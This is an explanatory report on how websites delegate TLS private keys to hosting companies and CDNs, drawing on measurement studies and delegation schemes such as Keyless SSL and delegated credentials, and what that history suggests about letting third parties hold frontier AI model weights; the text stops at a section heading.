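# Letting third parties serve frontier AI models: what the web's delegation of private keys teaches about custody of model weights

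## Private keys, model weights and what a host is given

Many organisations pay a hosting company to run the machines that deliver their website. The companies that train large AI models do something similar when they let a cloud provider, or a customer with its own data centre, run a model and answer requests to it. In both cases, an outsider holds something valuable. A website's host often has the site's private key, a secret number that proves the site's identity, while an AI model's host has the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model.

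Website owners have been sharing private keys with third parties for longer than AI developers have been sharing model weights. Researchers have measured the results, and engineers have built alternatives to sharing keys. Developers of frontier AI models (those that match or exceed the most capable models of their time) now face a similar choice about whether to share their weights with hosts. No published work seems to compare the two cases in full, so any lesson drawn from keys for weights is an inference and has to start from what keys and weights each do.

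### How a browser decides which site it has reached

When a person opens https://example.com, the "https" means that the connection uses TLS (Transport Layer Security), the protocol that protects web traffic. *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026) sets out what such a connection should guarantee even if an attacker controls the whole network between the browser and the server. Outsiders cannot read the data or change it unnoticed, and the server must always authenticate itself. Without server authentication, the browser might set up a private channel to an impostor.

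Authentication uses a pair of linked numbers, a private key and a public key. The holder of the private key can sign a message, and anyone can use the public key to check the signature but not to produce one. A server can therefore show that it holds the private key without revealing it. The browser also needs evidence that the public key belongs to example.com. That evidence is a certificate, a statement that binds a domain name to a public key and is signed by a certificate authority (CA), an organisation that browsers trust to issue such statements.

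Before it signs, the CA checks that the applicant controls the domain name. Let's Encrypt's *How It Works* (2025) describes how one large CA does this automatically. The applicant's software requests a certificate for example.com, and the CA responds with a challenge. In the most common kind, which Let's Encrypt's *Challenge Types* (2026) explains, the CA issues a token and the applicant has to put a file containing it at a set address on the site. The CA then checks for the file from several points on the internet, because this exchange cannot use HTTPS and an attacker might tamper with a single route. Once the check succeeds, the applicant sends its public key and a signature made with the matching private key, which never has to leave the applicant's machine. The CA then returns the certificate.

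Browsers trust the CA because browser makers ship their software with a set of root certificates. A browser accepts a site's certificate if it can follow a chain of signatures from that certificate back to one of the roots. The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body of CAs and browser makers, writes the common rules, which bind CAs only because browser makers adopt and enforce them. Under the Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements* (2026), a new website certificate can be valid for at most 200 days. The limit falls to 100 days in March 2027 and to 47 in March 2029.

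Once a site has a certificate, a visit begins with a short exchange called the handshake. The browser sends a random number and its half of a key exchange. The server replies with its own half, and the two sides combine the halves into new secret keys that encrypt everything afterwards. The server then sends its certificate, followed by a signature made with the private key over a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of all the messages so far, including the certificate. The browser checks the signature against the public key in the certificate, and the standard requires it to end the connection if the check fails. The browser must also check that the name in the certificate is the one the person asked for. Because the signature covers the browser's random number, an impostor cannot reuse a signature from an earlier visit.

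In this exchange, the current version of TLS uses the private key only to sign. The encryption keys come from the one-time exchange of halves. Someone who steals the private key can pose as example.com from then on, but cannot use it to decrypt recordings of past visits. Rescorla calls this protection of past visits forward secrecy.

The browser has verified that the machine at the other end can sign with the private key for example.com, but not who owns or operates that machine.

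### A company between the visitor and the owner

A content delivery network (CDN) is a company that serves other people's pages from many locations, so that each visitor gets them from a nearby server. Many CDNs also shield sites from attack. The site's owner keeps its own machine, the origin server, and the CDN's "edge" servers stand between it and the public, which makes the CDN a man in the middle with the owner's permission. Chuat, Abdou and colleagues (2020), in *Delegation and Revocation, the Missing Links in the Web's Chain of Trust*, point out that TLS was built to keep anyone out of that position.

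Owners usually send visitors to a CDN by changing their entries in the domain name system, which translates names into network addresses. They can give the CDN control of the whole domain's entries, or redirect a single subdomain such as s1.example.com. After either change, a browser connecting to example.com still requires a certificate for example.com. If the CDN presented a valid certificate for its own name instead, the browser should reject it, because it could not distinguish the CDN from an attacker who had intercepted the connection.

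To serve example.com under that name, a CDN needs something that browsers accept for it. The owner can avoid this need for particular images or videos by rewriting their addresses to point to the CDN's own domain, so that the CDN can use its own certificate. Chuat and colleagues note that the CDN can then no longer offer protections such as filtering out floods of hostile traffic.

The simplest way to let a CDN answer as example.com is to give it the owner's private key. *Measurement and Analysis of Private Key Sharing in the HTTPS Ecosystem* (Cangialosi, Chung and colleagues, 2016) describes how the visitor's connection then ends at one of the CDN's servers, while the handshake identifies that server to the browser as example.com. Most users have no way to detect this.

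Cangialosi and colleagues count three arrangements as key sharing: uploading a key to a CDN, running a site on a rented virtual machine, where the provider can read the key from memory, and keeping a site's servers in a provider's building, where the provider's staff can reach them. They reason that in each case the owner trusts the provider not to take the key and to protect it from thieves and the provider's own employees. Some hosts obtain the certificate themselves on a customer's behalf, so the owner may never have held the key. Key sharing is widespread, though engineers have also designed ways for a host to prove the owner's name without the owner's key.

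### What weights are, and why a host needs to read them

The model behind a chat assistant consists of its weights, a very large set of numbers, and its architecture, a fixed scheme for combining those numbers with an input. A long training process sets the weights. The largest models have from hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by Pattern Labs, a security company, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. At two bytes per weight, a common format, a trillion weights take up two terabytes.

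Running a trained model is called inference. The computer splits the user's text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns them into numbers, and multiplies those by the weights in layer after layer until it has a score for every possible next token. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. All of this arithmetic needs the actual values of the weights. A technique called homomorphic encryption allows calculation on numbers that stay encrypted, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in 2025 that it was not yet mature enough for inference at this scale. Weights can therefore travel and sit on a disk in encrypted form, but some processor has to hold them in readable form whenever the model answers. (Special hardware, under the name of confidential computing, tries to hide that readable copy from whoever operates the machine.)

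The weights also account for most of a model's cost. RAND (2024), a research organisation that studied how to protect weights, describes them as the product of all the hard parts of training: computing power, data and research. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copies the weights avoids those costs but still needs the architecture, which RAND thinks might be inferred from the structure of the weights, and enough hardware to run the model. RAND put the cost of running it at under half a cent per thousand tokens. These figures are for models from 2023 and are a poor guide to today's prices, but even then, making a model cost far more than running a copy.

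A thief can also run the copy without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. RAND notes that once a developer has published a model's weights, guarding particular copies no longer has any value. Custody therefore matters only for models whose weights are unpublished.

### The developer, the host and the customer

Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish three parties to inference. The developer trained the model and controls its weights, the customer supplies the input and receives the output, and the host provides the computers. The roles can overlap. A bank that runs a developer's model in its own data centre is both customer and host, and a company that has adapted someone else's base model with its own data may count as the owner of the result.

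There are two kinds of hosting. A cloud company may rent out machines, storage and AI chips, on which the developer builds and runs its own service. Or the cloud company may run the model itself and sell access through its own interface, as Amazon, Google and Microsoft all do. Cangialosi and colleagues would say that a website on a rented virtual machine has shared its private key. By the same test, even a developer that only rents machines has shared its model's weights, unless something stops the provider from reading the memory.

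When the host runs the service, the developer may see very little of it. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers models from a range of developers through Bedrock. According to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, each developer's models run in a dedicated account inside AWS, and the developer has no access to that account. This is good for customers who want to keep their prompts from the developer, but it also means the developer cannot log in to check what is happening to its own model.

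The developer wants to keep its weights secret from the host and the customer, and the customer wants to keep its data secret from the host and the developer. The host wants to be able to assure both that it can't read the weights or the data. These wishes conflict when the developer also wants to monitor for misuse, because that usually means somebody reads what customers send.

### A secret, a right and a set of duties

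When an owner or a developer (the principal) engages a host, it may hand over a secret. It may also grant the host a right to act in its name, so that other people treat the host's actions as the principal's own. And it may impose duties about how the host serves. These three are separate, even when a single transfer conveys more than one of them.

A website's private key is both a secret and a right to act as the website. Browsers accept any machine as example.com if it presents the site's certificate and signs correctly with the key. An owner who gives a CDN the key therefore lets it act as example.com for as long as browsers accept the certificate, and anyone who steals the key from the CDN can do the same. The owner can't grant a narrower right by sharing the key. Even if a contract allowed the CDN to serve only images, browsers would still accept other content from it as example.com's.

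Some duties come from the CA. The CA/Browser Forum requires CAs to make every applicant promise to protect the private key and keep it confidential, to install the certificate only on servers reachable at the names listed in it, and to ask promptly for its cancellation if anyone may have misused the key. An applicant can make these promises on behalf of another party in a hosting relationship. The Forum defines a compromised key as one that an unauthorised person has seen or had access to, so deliberately sharing a key with a chosen host does not seem to count. None of these promises covers whether the host delivers the owner's pages unaltered or what it records about visitors, so an owner who cares about those things has to address them in its own contract with the host.

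Model weights are both a secret and the product itself. A private key does not generate web pages, and its value depends on how browsers respond to signatures made with it. A full copy of the weights, however, works as well as the original on suitable hardware, whether or not anyone recognises the holder's right to run it.

On the other hand, a thief with a copy of the weights cannot use them to pass as the developer, and may not want to. The right to offer a model under the developer's name comes from contracts and trade marks. A developer can grant that right without handing over the weights, for example to a reseller that forwards each request to the developer's own servers. When a customer connects to a cloud provider, the TLS handshake proves that the customer has reached the provider's domain, but not which weights produced the answer.

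Duties probably matter more for a model than for a web page. Developers use safeguards such as classifiers, refusals, monitoring and account checks to prevent misuse. Some of these work outside the weights, so a host that receives only the weights can serve the model without them. Bedrock provides an example of a duty that runs from the host back to the developer. AWS says generally that Bedrock does not store customers' inputs and outputs or share them with developers. For certain models, however, AWS's data retention documentation says that customers must accept a setting under which Bedrock may keep their data and share it with the developer, according to that developer's requirements.

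Before letting a third party serve its model, a developer has to decide whether the host gets the weights at all, and whether the host's staff could ever read them. If the host does get them, the developer needs terms that set which customers the host may serve, which safeguards it must run and what it must report. The developer also needs some evidence that the host is keeping to those terms, and a way to end the arrangement that works even when the host has a copy of the weights.

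## What happened when websites gave hosts their keys

By the early 2010s, CDNs were serving encrypted pages for thousands of popular websites. *When HTTPS Meets CDN* (Liang, Jiang and colleagues, 2014) examined how 20 CDNs did this, along with their customers among the million most popular sites. Of the 10,721 customer sites that could be reached over HTTPS, only 3,350 presented a valid certificate. The rest triggered browser warnings, although most of them would only have redirected the visitor to an unencrypted page or returned an error.

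Among the sites with valid certificates, 2,152 had uploaded their own certificate and private key to the CDN. The CDN could then copy the key to servers around the world, so it could be stolen from more places. Site owners who later wanted to leave the CDN couldn't take the key back, so they had to ask their certificate authority to cancel the certificate and issue a new one, which could be slow and expensive.

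The other 1,198 sites kept their private keys. Their CDN had obtained its own certificate and had the customer's domain added to it, often alongside the domains of many other customers. Browsers accepted the CDN's key for the customer's domain, so the CDN could impersonate the site just as well as if it held the site's own key.

### Certificates shared by strangers

Cangialosi and colleagues call a certificate that lists many unrelated customers a "cruise-liner" certificate. One of their examples covered Monsanto, the American Automobile Association, the fitness company Jazzercise and dozens of others. CDNs grouped customers this way because, in early versions of the encryption protocol, a server had to present its certificate before it knew which site the browser wanted. Each network address could therefore carry only one certificate, and addresses were scarce and cost money. A later extension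 let the browser name the site first, but CDNs were reluctant to cut off visitors whose older browsers did not support it.

Cruise-liner certificates made up 3.2% of the valid certificates that Cangialosi and colleagues collected, but 10.8% of the organisations in their data appeared on at least one. A few certificates listed more than 300 organisations.

It's unclear who should be able to cancel a certificate that lists several customers. Anyone with its private key can impersonate all of them, so each customer has a reason to want it cancelled if something goes wrong. But cancelling it could cut off the other customers, who may not have agreed. The certificate standard does not cover this case. Cangialosi and colleagues infer that in practice only the host had the key and the right to cancel. Nobody can remove a single name from a certificate once a CA has signed it, so the host has to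 get a new certificate for the remaining customers and then ask the CA to cancel the old one.

Liang and colleagues tested whether hosts took that last step. They set up a website and signed up with Incapsula, a CDN whose certificates came from the CA GlobalSign. About half an hour later, GlobalSign emailed them to ask permission to add their domain to Incapsula's certificate, and the site was working a few minutes after they agreed. They then cancelled the service, and within an hour Incapsula had replaced the certificate on all its servers with one that left out their domain. A month later, GlobalSign had still not cancelled the old certificate, and contacting its customer service had not helped.

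Researchers watched 1,198 sites on shared certificates for three months and saw CDNs replace a certificate 1,865 times, mostly because customers had joined or left. The CAs cancelled none of the abandoned certificates, so customers who had left still depended on their former CDN to keep the old key safe and not misuse it. They could do little about this, because the CDN's own CA had issued the certificate and the CDN had no commercial reason to help a former customer.

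In the same study, Liang and colleagues also tested the link over which a CDN fetches pages from the owner's server, and found it insecure at all five CDNs they tested. Two did not encrypt it. Cloudflare and Incapsula encrypted it but accepted a certificate that the researchers had made themselves, while Amazon's CloudFront accepted a genuine certificate for the wrong domain. An attacker on that link could have replaced the owner's pages, and the visitor's browser would still have reported a secure connection to the owner, because these CDNs could use the key to vouch for pages without checking that they came from the owner. Cloudflare added a proper check in February 2014, after the researchers reported the flaw.

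### How many owners shared their keys

Cangialosi and colleagues set out to measure key sharing with every kind of host, not only the CDNs that Liang and colleagues covered. They used 74 scans of the internet's main address space, made roughly weekly between October 2013 and March 2015. Each scan recorded the certificate that each address presented. After discarding invalid certificates, they had about 5.1 million, covering 2.55 million domains.

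For each certificate, the researchers needed to know who owned the domain and who ran the server, and there is no public list of either. To find owners, they grouped domains that had a contact email address in common in their registration records. They first removed the addresses of privacy services, and used a clustering algorithm to break up groups that had formed only because a registrar had put its own email address on its customers' records. This gave them about 1.2 million organisations. To find hosts, they used the names that network operators publish for their IP addresses or, failing that, the organisation responsible for that part of the network. If the domain belonged to one organisation and the server's IP address to another, they counted the key as shared.

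By this measure, 76.5% of organisations shared at least one private key with an outside host. Most of them used a single host, though some keys were spread across hundreds. Sharing was more common among the most and least popular sites than among those in between. Even among extended validation certificates, where owners pay the CA to check their identity more thoroughly, third parties served 99.1%.

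Keys were also concentrated at a few companies. The largest host had keys from 266,110 organisations, and according to Cangialosi and colleagues' conference slides, the top 1% of hosts held keys for 86% of all organisations. The team then considered an attacker who could break into whichever hosts would yield the most keys. One host could yield keys for 60.2% of the 1,000 most popular sites, and ten could yield keys for 45.3% of all the domains in the data.

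Cangialosi and colleagues describe their cases as potential sharing, because owning a network address does not prove that a company can reach the machine using it. A website might run its own locked data centre inside somebody else's network, though they think this is rare. They had no reliable list of owners and hosts to check their method against, only their own inspection of the results. The scans also missed certificates that a server shows only after the browser has named a site, and the data is now more than ten years old.

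The figures for the hypothetical attacker are even less certain, because they assume that breaking into a host exposes every key it holds. The researchers doubt that anyone but an extremely powerful attacker could do this. In a real breach in 2021, an intruder got into the hosting company GoDaddy's system for managed WordPress sites. GoDaddy's statement, quoted by NDTV, said the intruder had been inside since 6 September. Dark Reading's *GoDaddy Breach Exposes SSL Keys of Managed WordPress Hosting Customers* (2021) reported that the company found the breach on 17 November. The intruder got the email addresses of up to 1.2 million customers, but private keys only "for a subset of active customers".

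GoDaddy did not say how large the subset was, but *Stale TLS Certificates* (Ma, Faulkenberry and colleagues, 2023) gives an idea of the scale. It found 286,000 certificates that CAs had cancelled between October 2021 and May 2023, giving key compromise as the reason. GoDaddy, which is also a CA, cancelled over 65% of them in November and December 2021 because of this breach. One break-in therefore exposed keys for a very large number of certificates, but far from everything the host had, so it seems best to read the 60.2% as a ceiling on the damage from a single breach.

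### How hosts and owners responded to Heartbleed

Websites that give a host their key also tend to hand over management of the certificate. Heartbleed, a security flaw announced on 7 April 2014, let researchers compare how well hosts and owners did that work. It was a bug in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, that let outsiders read parts of a server's memory, which could include its private key. Everyone with a vulnerable server had to fix the software, get a new certificate with a new key, and ask the CA to cancel the old certificate.

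Another research team had already listed the more than 120,000 vulnerable certificates, with the dates on which CAs replaced and cancelled them. Cangialosi and colleagues split this list by who managed each certificate, which they again had to infer. They reasoned that a host that gets certificates for its customers will mostly use one CA, while customers who get their own will use various CAs. They therefore assumed that a host managed the certificates if a single CA had signed at least half of them. The most common CA had signed 95.5% of the certificates at Cloudflare and 24.3% at Amazon, which fits what they knew of the two companies. By this test, hosts managed certificates for about a third of all domains.

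Most hosts had low cancellation rates for vulnerable certificates, whether the hosts or their customers managed them. When customers managed their own, the median host saw 1.7% of its vulnerable certificates cancelled. Of the hosts that managed certificates for their customers, 66% cancelled none. The best of these hosts cancelled 94%, compared with 52% at the best host whose customers managed their own.

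Overall, the certificates managed by owners were ahead for about the first eight days, after which the host-managed ones overtook them and stayed ahead. Cangialosi and colleagues suggest that a host may have thousands of certificates and only a few people to deal with them, so one slow administrator delays many customers, but all of them benefit at once when that administrator acts. The hosts installed new certificates in large numbers after about a week but were slower to have the old ones cancelled. The researchers suspect that CAs made it hard to cancel certificates in bulk.

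Cangialosi and colleagues conclude that hosts were slower but more thorough. That is true of the totals, but it depends a lot on one company, Cloudflare. On their slides, they label a block of Cloudflare's cancellations, redraw the curve without it, and describe hosts as only "slightly more thorough". An owner who picked a managing host at random in 2014 would probably have got one that cancelled nothing. This suggests that a developer choosing who will run its model would find a host's own record in past incidents a better guide than the general claim that big providers handle security better.

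Certificates managed by hosts were also somewhat better in ordinary times, with shorter validity periods than those managed by owners. A shorter period limits how long a compromised certificate stays valid if nobody cancels it. Some of the certificates left in place after Heartbleed had more than six years to run.

### Keys that outlast the contract

The abandoned certificates that Liang and colleagues found in 2013 were part of a larger problem. Ma and colleagues call a certificate stale if it is still valid but something it states is no longer true. For instance, when a customer moves to a new host, the old host may still have a working key and an unexpired certificate for the customer's domain.

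To count such cases, the researchers looked up the network records of hundreds of millions of domains every day from August to October 2022. If a domain pointed to Cloudflare one day and somewhere else the next, they checked whether Cloudflare still had a valid certificate it had obtained for that domain. In three months, 695,000 domains, or about 7,700 a day, left while Cloudflare still had valid keys for them. These stale certificates had a median of 300 days left before they expired.

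Ma and colleagues studied Cloudflare because it was the only large CDN whose certificates they could recognise, since each one listed a Cloudflare domain. At least 11 other CDNs also obtained certificates for customers, so the true total must be higher. But the count covers only the ability to impersonate a site, and the team acknowledges having no data on whether anyone used the keys. To use a key this way, a former host would also need to get between visitors and the real site, for example by controlling part of the network or tampering with the domain name system. Many of the customers probably left for ordinary reasons such as price, rather than any particular distrust of Cloudflare.

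Cloudflare had largely stopped using cruise-liner certificates by then. Ma and colleagues saw it begin replacing them with separate certificates for each domain around the middle of 2019. After the change, unrelated customers no longer shared a key, but a former host still had the same power over a customer who had left.

Many browsers did not check whether a CA had cancelled a certificate, so the researchers looked at expiry instead. They recalculated how long each stale certificate in their data would have lasted under a shorter limit. A 90-day limit would have cut the total time for which Cloudflare had valid keys for departed customers by 75%, and a 45-day limit would have cut it by 98%. The 47-day limit that takes effect in 2029 should therefore remove most of this problem, as long as the former host can't get a new certificate. But at the time of the study, a former host's software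 might have renewed a certificate after the customer left, because a CA that had confirmed an account's control of a domain could skip the check for the next 398 days.

Expiry works here because browsers reject expired certificates. Copies of a model's weights have no similar check, so a host that kept one after its contract ended could keep using it unless the developer had built a time limit into the system that runs it.

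### Reused keys and leaked keys

If two certificates contain the same public key, the same private key works for both. Reuse is therefore easy to count, but it is hard to tell from the counts why it happened. In *Measuring and Characterizing Propagation of Reuse RSA Certificates and Keys*, Nezhadian, Branca and colleagues (2024) examined more than 314 million certificates and found 14.9 million keys that appeared in more than one. They judged 44% of those keys to be weak. But when they traced certificates that appeared in several places, most belonged to devices such as routers from a few manufacturers. These manufacturers had put the same certificate into many devices, which is careless but has little to do with owners trusting hosts.

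*10% of TLS Certificates Reuse Private Keys* (Ayrey and Leon, 2024) describes a search of 7 billion certificates, done for Truffle Security, which makes tools for finding leaked secrets. The 10% includes certificates whose owners kept the old key when renewing, which some popular renewal software does by default. In a case closer to hosting, a large software company had used one private key for many clients' sites since 2014. In 2024 someone compromised the key. The company had six clients' certificates cancelled but missed 12 others, and later obtained certificates for seven more organisations using the same key.

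This is only one anecdote, about a company Ayrey and Leon do not name, but it shows how a firm can lose track of where it has used a secret. A developer with copies of its weights at several hosts would need a complete list of those copies before it could respond to a theft.

Programmers also leak keys by accident when they publish them along with their code. In *Private Key Leaks in the Wild* (2026), Ferry, Valadon and colleagues from Google and the security company GitGuardian studied 945,560 private keys that had appeared since 2021 on GitHub, where programmers share code, and DockerHub, where they share packaged software. Nobody can tell what a leaked key is for from the key alone, so the team compared the keys with Google's copy of the public logs in which CAs record new certificates. They matched 42,690 keys to 139,767 certificates. In September 2025, 2,622 of the matched keys still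 had a valid certificate. The team found only 80 certificates that CAs had cancelled, and the CAs gave a compromised key as the reason for three of them.

The researchers tried to warn the owners. They searched registration records and websites for contact details because only a minority of the certificates named an organisation. They sent more than 4,300 emails and received 54 replies. Even among companies they had identified with near certainty, only 36% answered. They also submitted nine reports through companies' bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for finding security flaws, and three of the companies asked for proof that the leak mattered.

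They then went to the CAs, which would cancel a certificate for anyone who could prove they had its private key. They submitted 2,193 certificates, and GitGuardian says the CAs cancelled most of them within 48 hours. GitGuardian puts the campaign's overall success at 97%, which seems generous because 58% of the 2,622 certificates had expired by January 2026 and would have stopped working anyway. Ferry and colleagues also found 78 certificates that were still valid, in addition to the 84 that GitGuardian counts as failures.

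The study covers leaks from code and software packages, and it can't show whether a key is more likely to leak once a host has it. It shows that the owner of a leaked secret may be hard to find and slow to act, and that the issuer can sometimes act faster. If model weights are stolen, there is no equivalent of a CA that can make the copy stop working.

### Why owners shared their keys anyway

Most owners shared their keys for practical reasons. Cangialosi and colleagues think cost and performance explain why the most and least popular sites did so more than the rest. Popular sites wanted pages to load quickly worldwide and to stay up under heavy traffic, and a CDN could spread the cost over many customers. Small sites wanted to avoid running a server. In both cases the host did the work more cheaply than the owner could, and often renewed the owner's certificates too.

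The risk was also easy for owners to ignore. Visitors could not see that a site had shared its key, so the owner was unlikely to lose any of them over it. If something went wrong, some of the harm would fall on those visitors. None of these studies documents a CDN using a customer's key against that customer, which may have reassured owners. However, the researchers were measuring who had keys and had little means of detecting misuse.

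For years, owners who wanted a CDN to protect a whole HTTPS site had no good alternative to giving it their private key. In 2014 Cloudflare introduced Keyless SSL, which lets an owner keep the key and sign each connection when the CDN asks. Two years later, Cangialosi and colleagues wrote that it was not yet in wide use. Better designs did not quickly end the practice of sharing keys. In December 2023, *Delegation of TLS Authentication to CDNs using Revocable Delegated Credentials* still described it as typical.

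## How a website can delegate without sharing its key

A website owner who wants a CDN to answer as example.com has two ways to avoid handing over the private key. The owner can sign each new connection when the CDN asks, or sign a statement in advance that lets the CDN use a key of its own. Signing each connection works with existing browsers, because the browser receives an ordinary certificate and signature. With an advance statement, the CDN doesn't have to wait for the owner, but browsers need new code to check most kinds of statement, and few browser makers have written it.

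### Signing each connection on the owner's server

The best-known form of remote signing is Cloudflare's Keyless SSL. The website's owner runs a key server that holds the private key. Cloudflare's edge servers have only the certificate, which is public, and handle every part of the handshake that does not need the key.

Chuat and colleagues describe two versions of the exchange. In the older one, which uses RSA encryption, the browser makes up a secret, encrypts it with the public key in the certificate and sends it to the edge server. The edge server cannot read the secret, so it forwards the secret to the key server, which decrypts it and returns it over an encrypted link. In the newer version, the handshake uses the private key only to sign. The edge server sends the key server a hash of the exchanged values, and the key server returns a signature, which the edge server passes to the browser.

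Either way, the CDN has the keys that encrypt the visit, so it can read and change everything that passes through it. But the owner can switch off the key server, and then the CDN can no longer complete a full handshake as example.com. A thief who breaks into an edge server doesn't get the private key, but may be able to send requests to the key server during the break-in.

Keeping this control makes the owner's site slower and less reliable. Each full handshake has to wait for a message to travel from the edge server to the key server and back. Sullivan and Ladd acknowledged in *Delegated Credentials for TLS* (Cloudflare, November 2019) that connections can fail if the key server is down. Many sites use Cloudflare to improve their availability, so they don't want to run a highly available server of their own.

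Remote signing has remained a specialist product. Cloudflare sells it only as an add-on for Enterprise customers. Alibaba Cloud's *Configure a keyless certificate* describes a similar service for customers whose policies require keys to stay on their own machines. CDNs can also use the method without involving the key's owner. Yoon, Chung and Kim observe in *Delegation of TLS Authentication to CDNs using Revocable Delegated Credentials* that Keyless SSL had come to manage customers' keys inside the CDN's own infrastructure. That may keep a key off the edge servers but still leaves it with the CDN.

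The first version of Keyless SSL also had security flaws. Chuat and colleagues report that a cryptographic analysis of the version for TLS 1.2 found new attacks and showed that the protocol did not meet its security goals. The protocol's messages suggest two weak points. A key server that decrypts whatever it receives might decrypt a secret copied from someone's earlier visit, which would let an attacker read a recording of that visit. And a key server that sees only a hash can't tell what it is signing. The researchers proposed a new design with a proof of security, but Thompson, Sadeghi Jahromi and Abdou (2025) say in *Fine-grained CDN Delegation* that it adds a lot of overhead to the handshake.

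An older technique, SSL splitting, also protects the content. The owner's server computes an authentication code for every block of data, and the CDN supplies the matching content from its cache, so the CDN can't alter a page without the browser detecting it. However, the CDN has to wait for the owner's server throughout the visit, not just at the start, which removes much of the benefit of using a CDN.

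### Proxy certificates

Proxy certificates come from grid computing, in which institutions pooled their computers for large jobs. A program running on somebody else's machine often had to act for the user who started it. Under RFC 3820, a 2004 standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), users could sign a temporary certificate for the program instead of giving it their long-term private key.

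Web browsers would reject such a certificate because normally only CAs may sign certificates, and a flag in each certificate shows whether its holder is a CA. Chuat and colleagues worked out how browsers could make an exception for owners who delegate their own domains. In their scheme, the CDN generates a key pair and sends the owner the public key, for instance through the CDN's customer website. The owner signs a certificate that binds this key to the names the CDN may serve. The CDN then shows browsers this proxy certificate, the owner's certificate and the CA certificates above it, and signs the handshake with its own private key.

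The owner's key doesn't have to be online. Chuat and colleagues suggest that a bank could keep it on a machine with no network connection, which would display each new proxy certificate as a QR code for a camera to read. A less cautious owner could run a server that automatically signs a new certificate every few hours. The CDN can keep the same key pair, since each new certificate only extends how long the CDN can use it. The owner ends the arrangement by not signing the next certificate.

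A browser would check the chain in two stages. It would first check the owner's certificate in the usual way. It would then take that certificate as the starting point for the proxy certificates, ignore the CA flag, and work out after each one which names the chain still allows:

PSTᵢ = PSTᵢ₋₁ ∩ NCᵢ ∩ (SANᵢ ∪ CNᵢ)

Here i numbers the proxy certificates, starting at 1 for the one the owner signed. PSTᵢ (for "permitted subtrees") is the set of names still allowed after certificate i. SANᵢ is the set of names in certificate i's "subject alternative name" field, where certificates list the domains they cover. CNᵢ is the name in its older "common name" field. NCᵢ is the set of names allowed by its "name constraints" field, or all names if it has no such field. ∩ keeps only the names in both sets, and ∪ combines two sets. The calculation starts from the names in the owner's certificate, so PST₀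 = SAN₀ ∪ CN₀.

Suppose the owner has a certificate for www.example.com and admin.example.com. It signs a proxy certificate for a CDN that lists only www.example.com and has no name constraints. Then

PST₁ = {www.example.com, admin.example.com} ∩ {all names} ∩ {www.example.com} = {www.example.com}.

The CDN now wants a partner to serve visitors in another country, so it signs a second proxy certificate for the partner's key. If this lists www.example.com, PST₂ is again {www.example.com} and browsers accept the partner. If it lists admin.example.com instead,

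PST₂ = {www.example.com} ∩ {all names} ∩ {admin.example.com} = ∅,

the empty set, and browsers reject the partner, even though the owner's own certificate covers that name.

Each step can remove names but not add them. Every certificate in the chain must also be in date, so the CDN can't give its partner more time than it has itself. The owner can also set a path length, which limits how many more times others can pass the right on. A path length of 0 would have stopped the CDN from authorising the partner.

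Owners could use proxy certificates for other purposes. An owner with a certificate for *.example.com, which covers all its immediate subdomains, could give each subdomain's server a separate key and a proxy certificate valid only for that subdomain. A break-in at one server would then not expose the others. Chuat and colleagues also suggest that proxy certificates include instructions for the browser, such as whether to let a user click past a security error.

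They argue that proxy certificates should stay out of the public certificate logs. The logs exist to expose mistakes by CAs, and a thief with the owner's key can already impersonate the site without making a proxy certificate. Not logging proxy certificates would also keep private subdomain names out of public view. This argument seems weaker when a host can delegate further, because an owner might want a record of every partner its CDN has authorised and, without logs, would depend on the CDN to provide it.

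### Delegated credentials

Engineers from Cloudflare, Facebook, Mozilla and elsewhere worked on a simpler alternative, called delegated credentials. *Delegated Credentials for TLS and DTLS* (Barnes, Iyengar and colleagues, 2023) sets out the final version, published by the IETF as RFC 9345. Sullivan and Ladd compare a delegated credential to a power of attorney that lets the CDN's server temporarily act for the owner's server. The owner sends the credential to the CDN in advance, so the CDN does not have to contact the owner during a handshake.

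A delegated credential contains an expiry time, a public key and that key's signature algorithm. The CDN's servers hold the matching private key. The owner signs these three items together with its entire certificate, which ties the credential to that certificate alone. The owner also signs a fixed phrase that marks the credential as one for servers, so nobody can reuse it to identify a client.

The owner's certificate must have a special extension, DelegationUsage, which permits it to sign credentials. Browsers also have to opt in. A browser that accepts delegated credentials announces this in its first message and lists the signature algorithms it will take. If the announcement is missing, the CDN must not send a credential and has to use another method, such as remote signing. When a credential arrives, the browser makes these checks:

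1. It checks the owner's certificate in the usual way, including the site's name.
2. It checks that the credential has not expired.
3. It checks that the credential has no more than seven days left and expires before the certificate.
4. It checks that the algorithm in the credential is an allowed one and matches the one the CDN used in the handshake.
5. It checks that the owner's certificate has the DelegationUsage extension and permits digital signatures.
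6. It checks the owner's signature on the credential.

If any check fails, the browser must end the connection. Otherwise, it uses the public key in the credential to verify the CDN's signature on the handshake.

The seven-day limit applies to the time a credential has left. A credential has no start time of its own, so its expiry time is given in seconds from the start of the owner's certificate. Suppose the certificate starts on 1 March and the expiry time is 864,000 seconds, or ten days, so the credential expires on 11 March. A browser would reject it on 2 March, when it has nine days left, but accept it from 4 March, when it has seven.

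This means that somebody with brief access to the owner's key, or to a server that signs with it, could sign a credential for every week of the certificate's remaining life and use each one when its week came. About 29 credentials would cover a 200-day certificate. Sullivan and Ladd give this risk as a reason for requiring the special extension. An owner that keeps its key in a secure device may assume that brief access does little lasting damage, and shouldn't lose that protection without choosing to.

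Cloudflare's service may be exposed to this. According to Cloudflare's *Keyless delegation*, the company creates the credentials itself and has the customer's key server sign them through the same mechanism it uses for ordinary handshakes. If the key server receives only a hash, it can't check the expiry time, so the customer relies on Cloudflare to request only short-lived credentials. Cloudflare says its credentials stop working within 24 hours if the customer turns the service off.

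A delegated credential covers every name in the owner's certificate, so an owner who wants to delegate only www.example.com needs a separate certificate for that name from a CA. The CDN can't sign a further credential for a partner, and giving the partner the credential's private key would be key sharing again.

The owner also can't cancel a credential early without having the CA cancel the certificate that signed it, and browsers often miss such cancellations. Barnes and colleagues warn owners not to give credentials to parties they don't trust, because anyone with the credential's private key can impersonate the site until the credential expires.

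Short lifetimes can also cause a browser to reject a valid credential if the device's clock is wrong. Sullivan and Ladd say that wrong clocks cause a third of certificate errors in Chrome, and in 2019 they did not yet know how many connections would fail for this reason.

### Who supports delegated credentials in 2026

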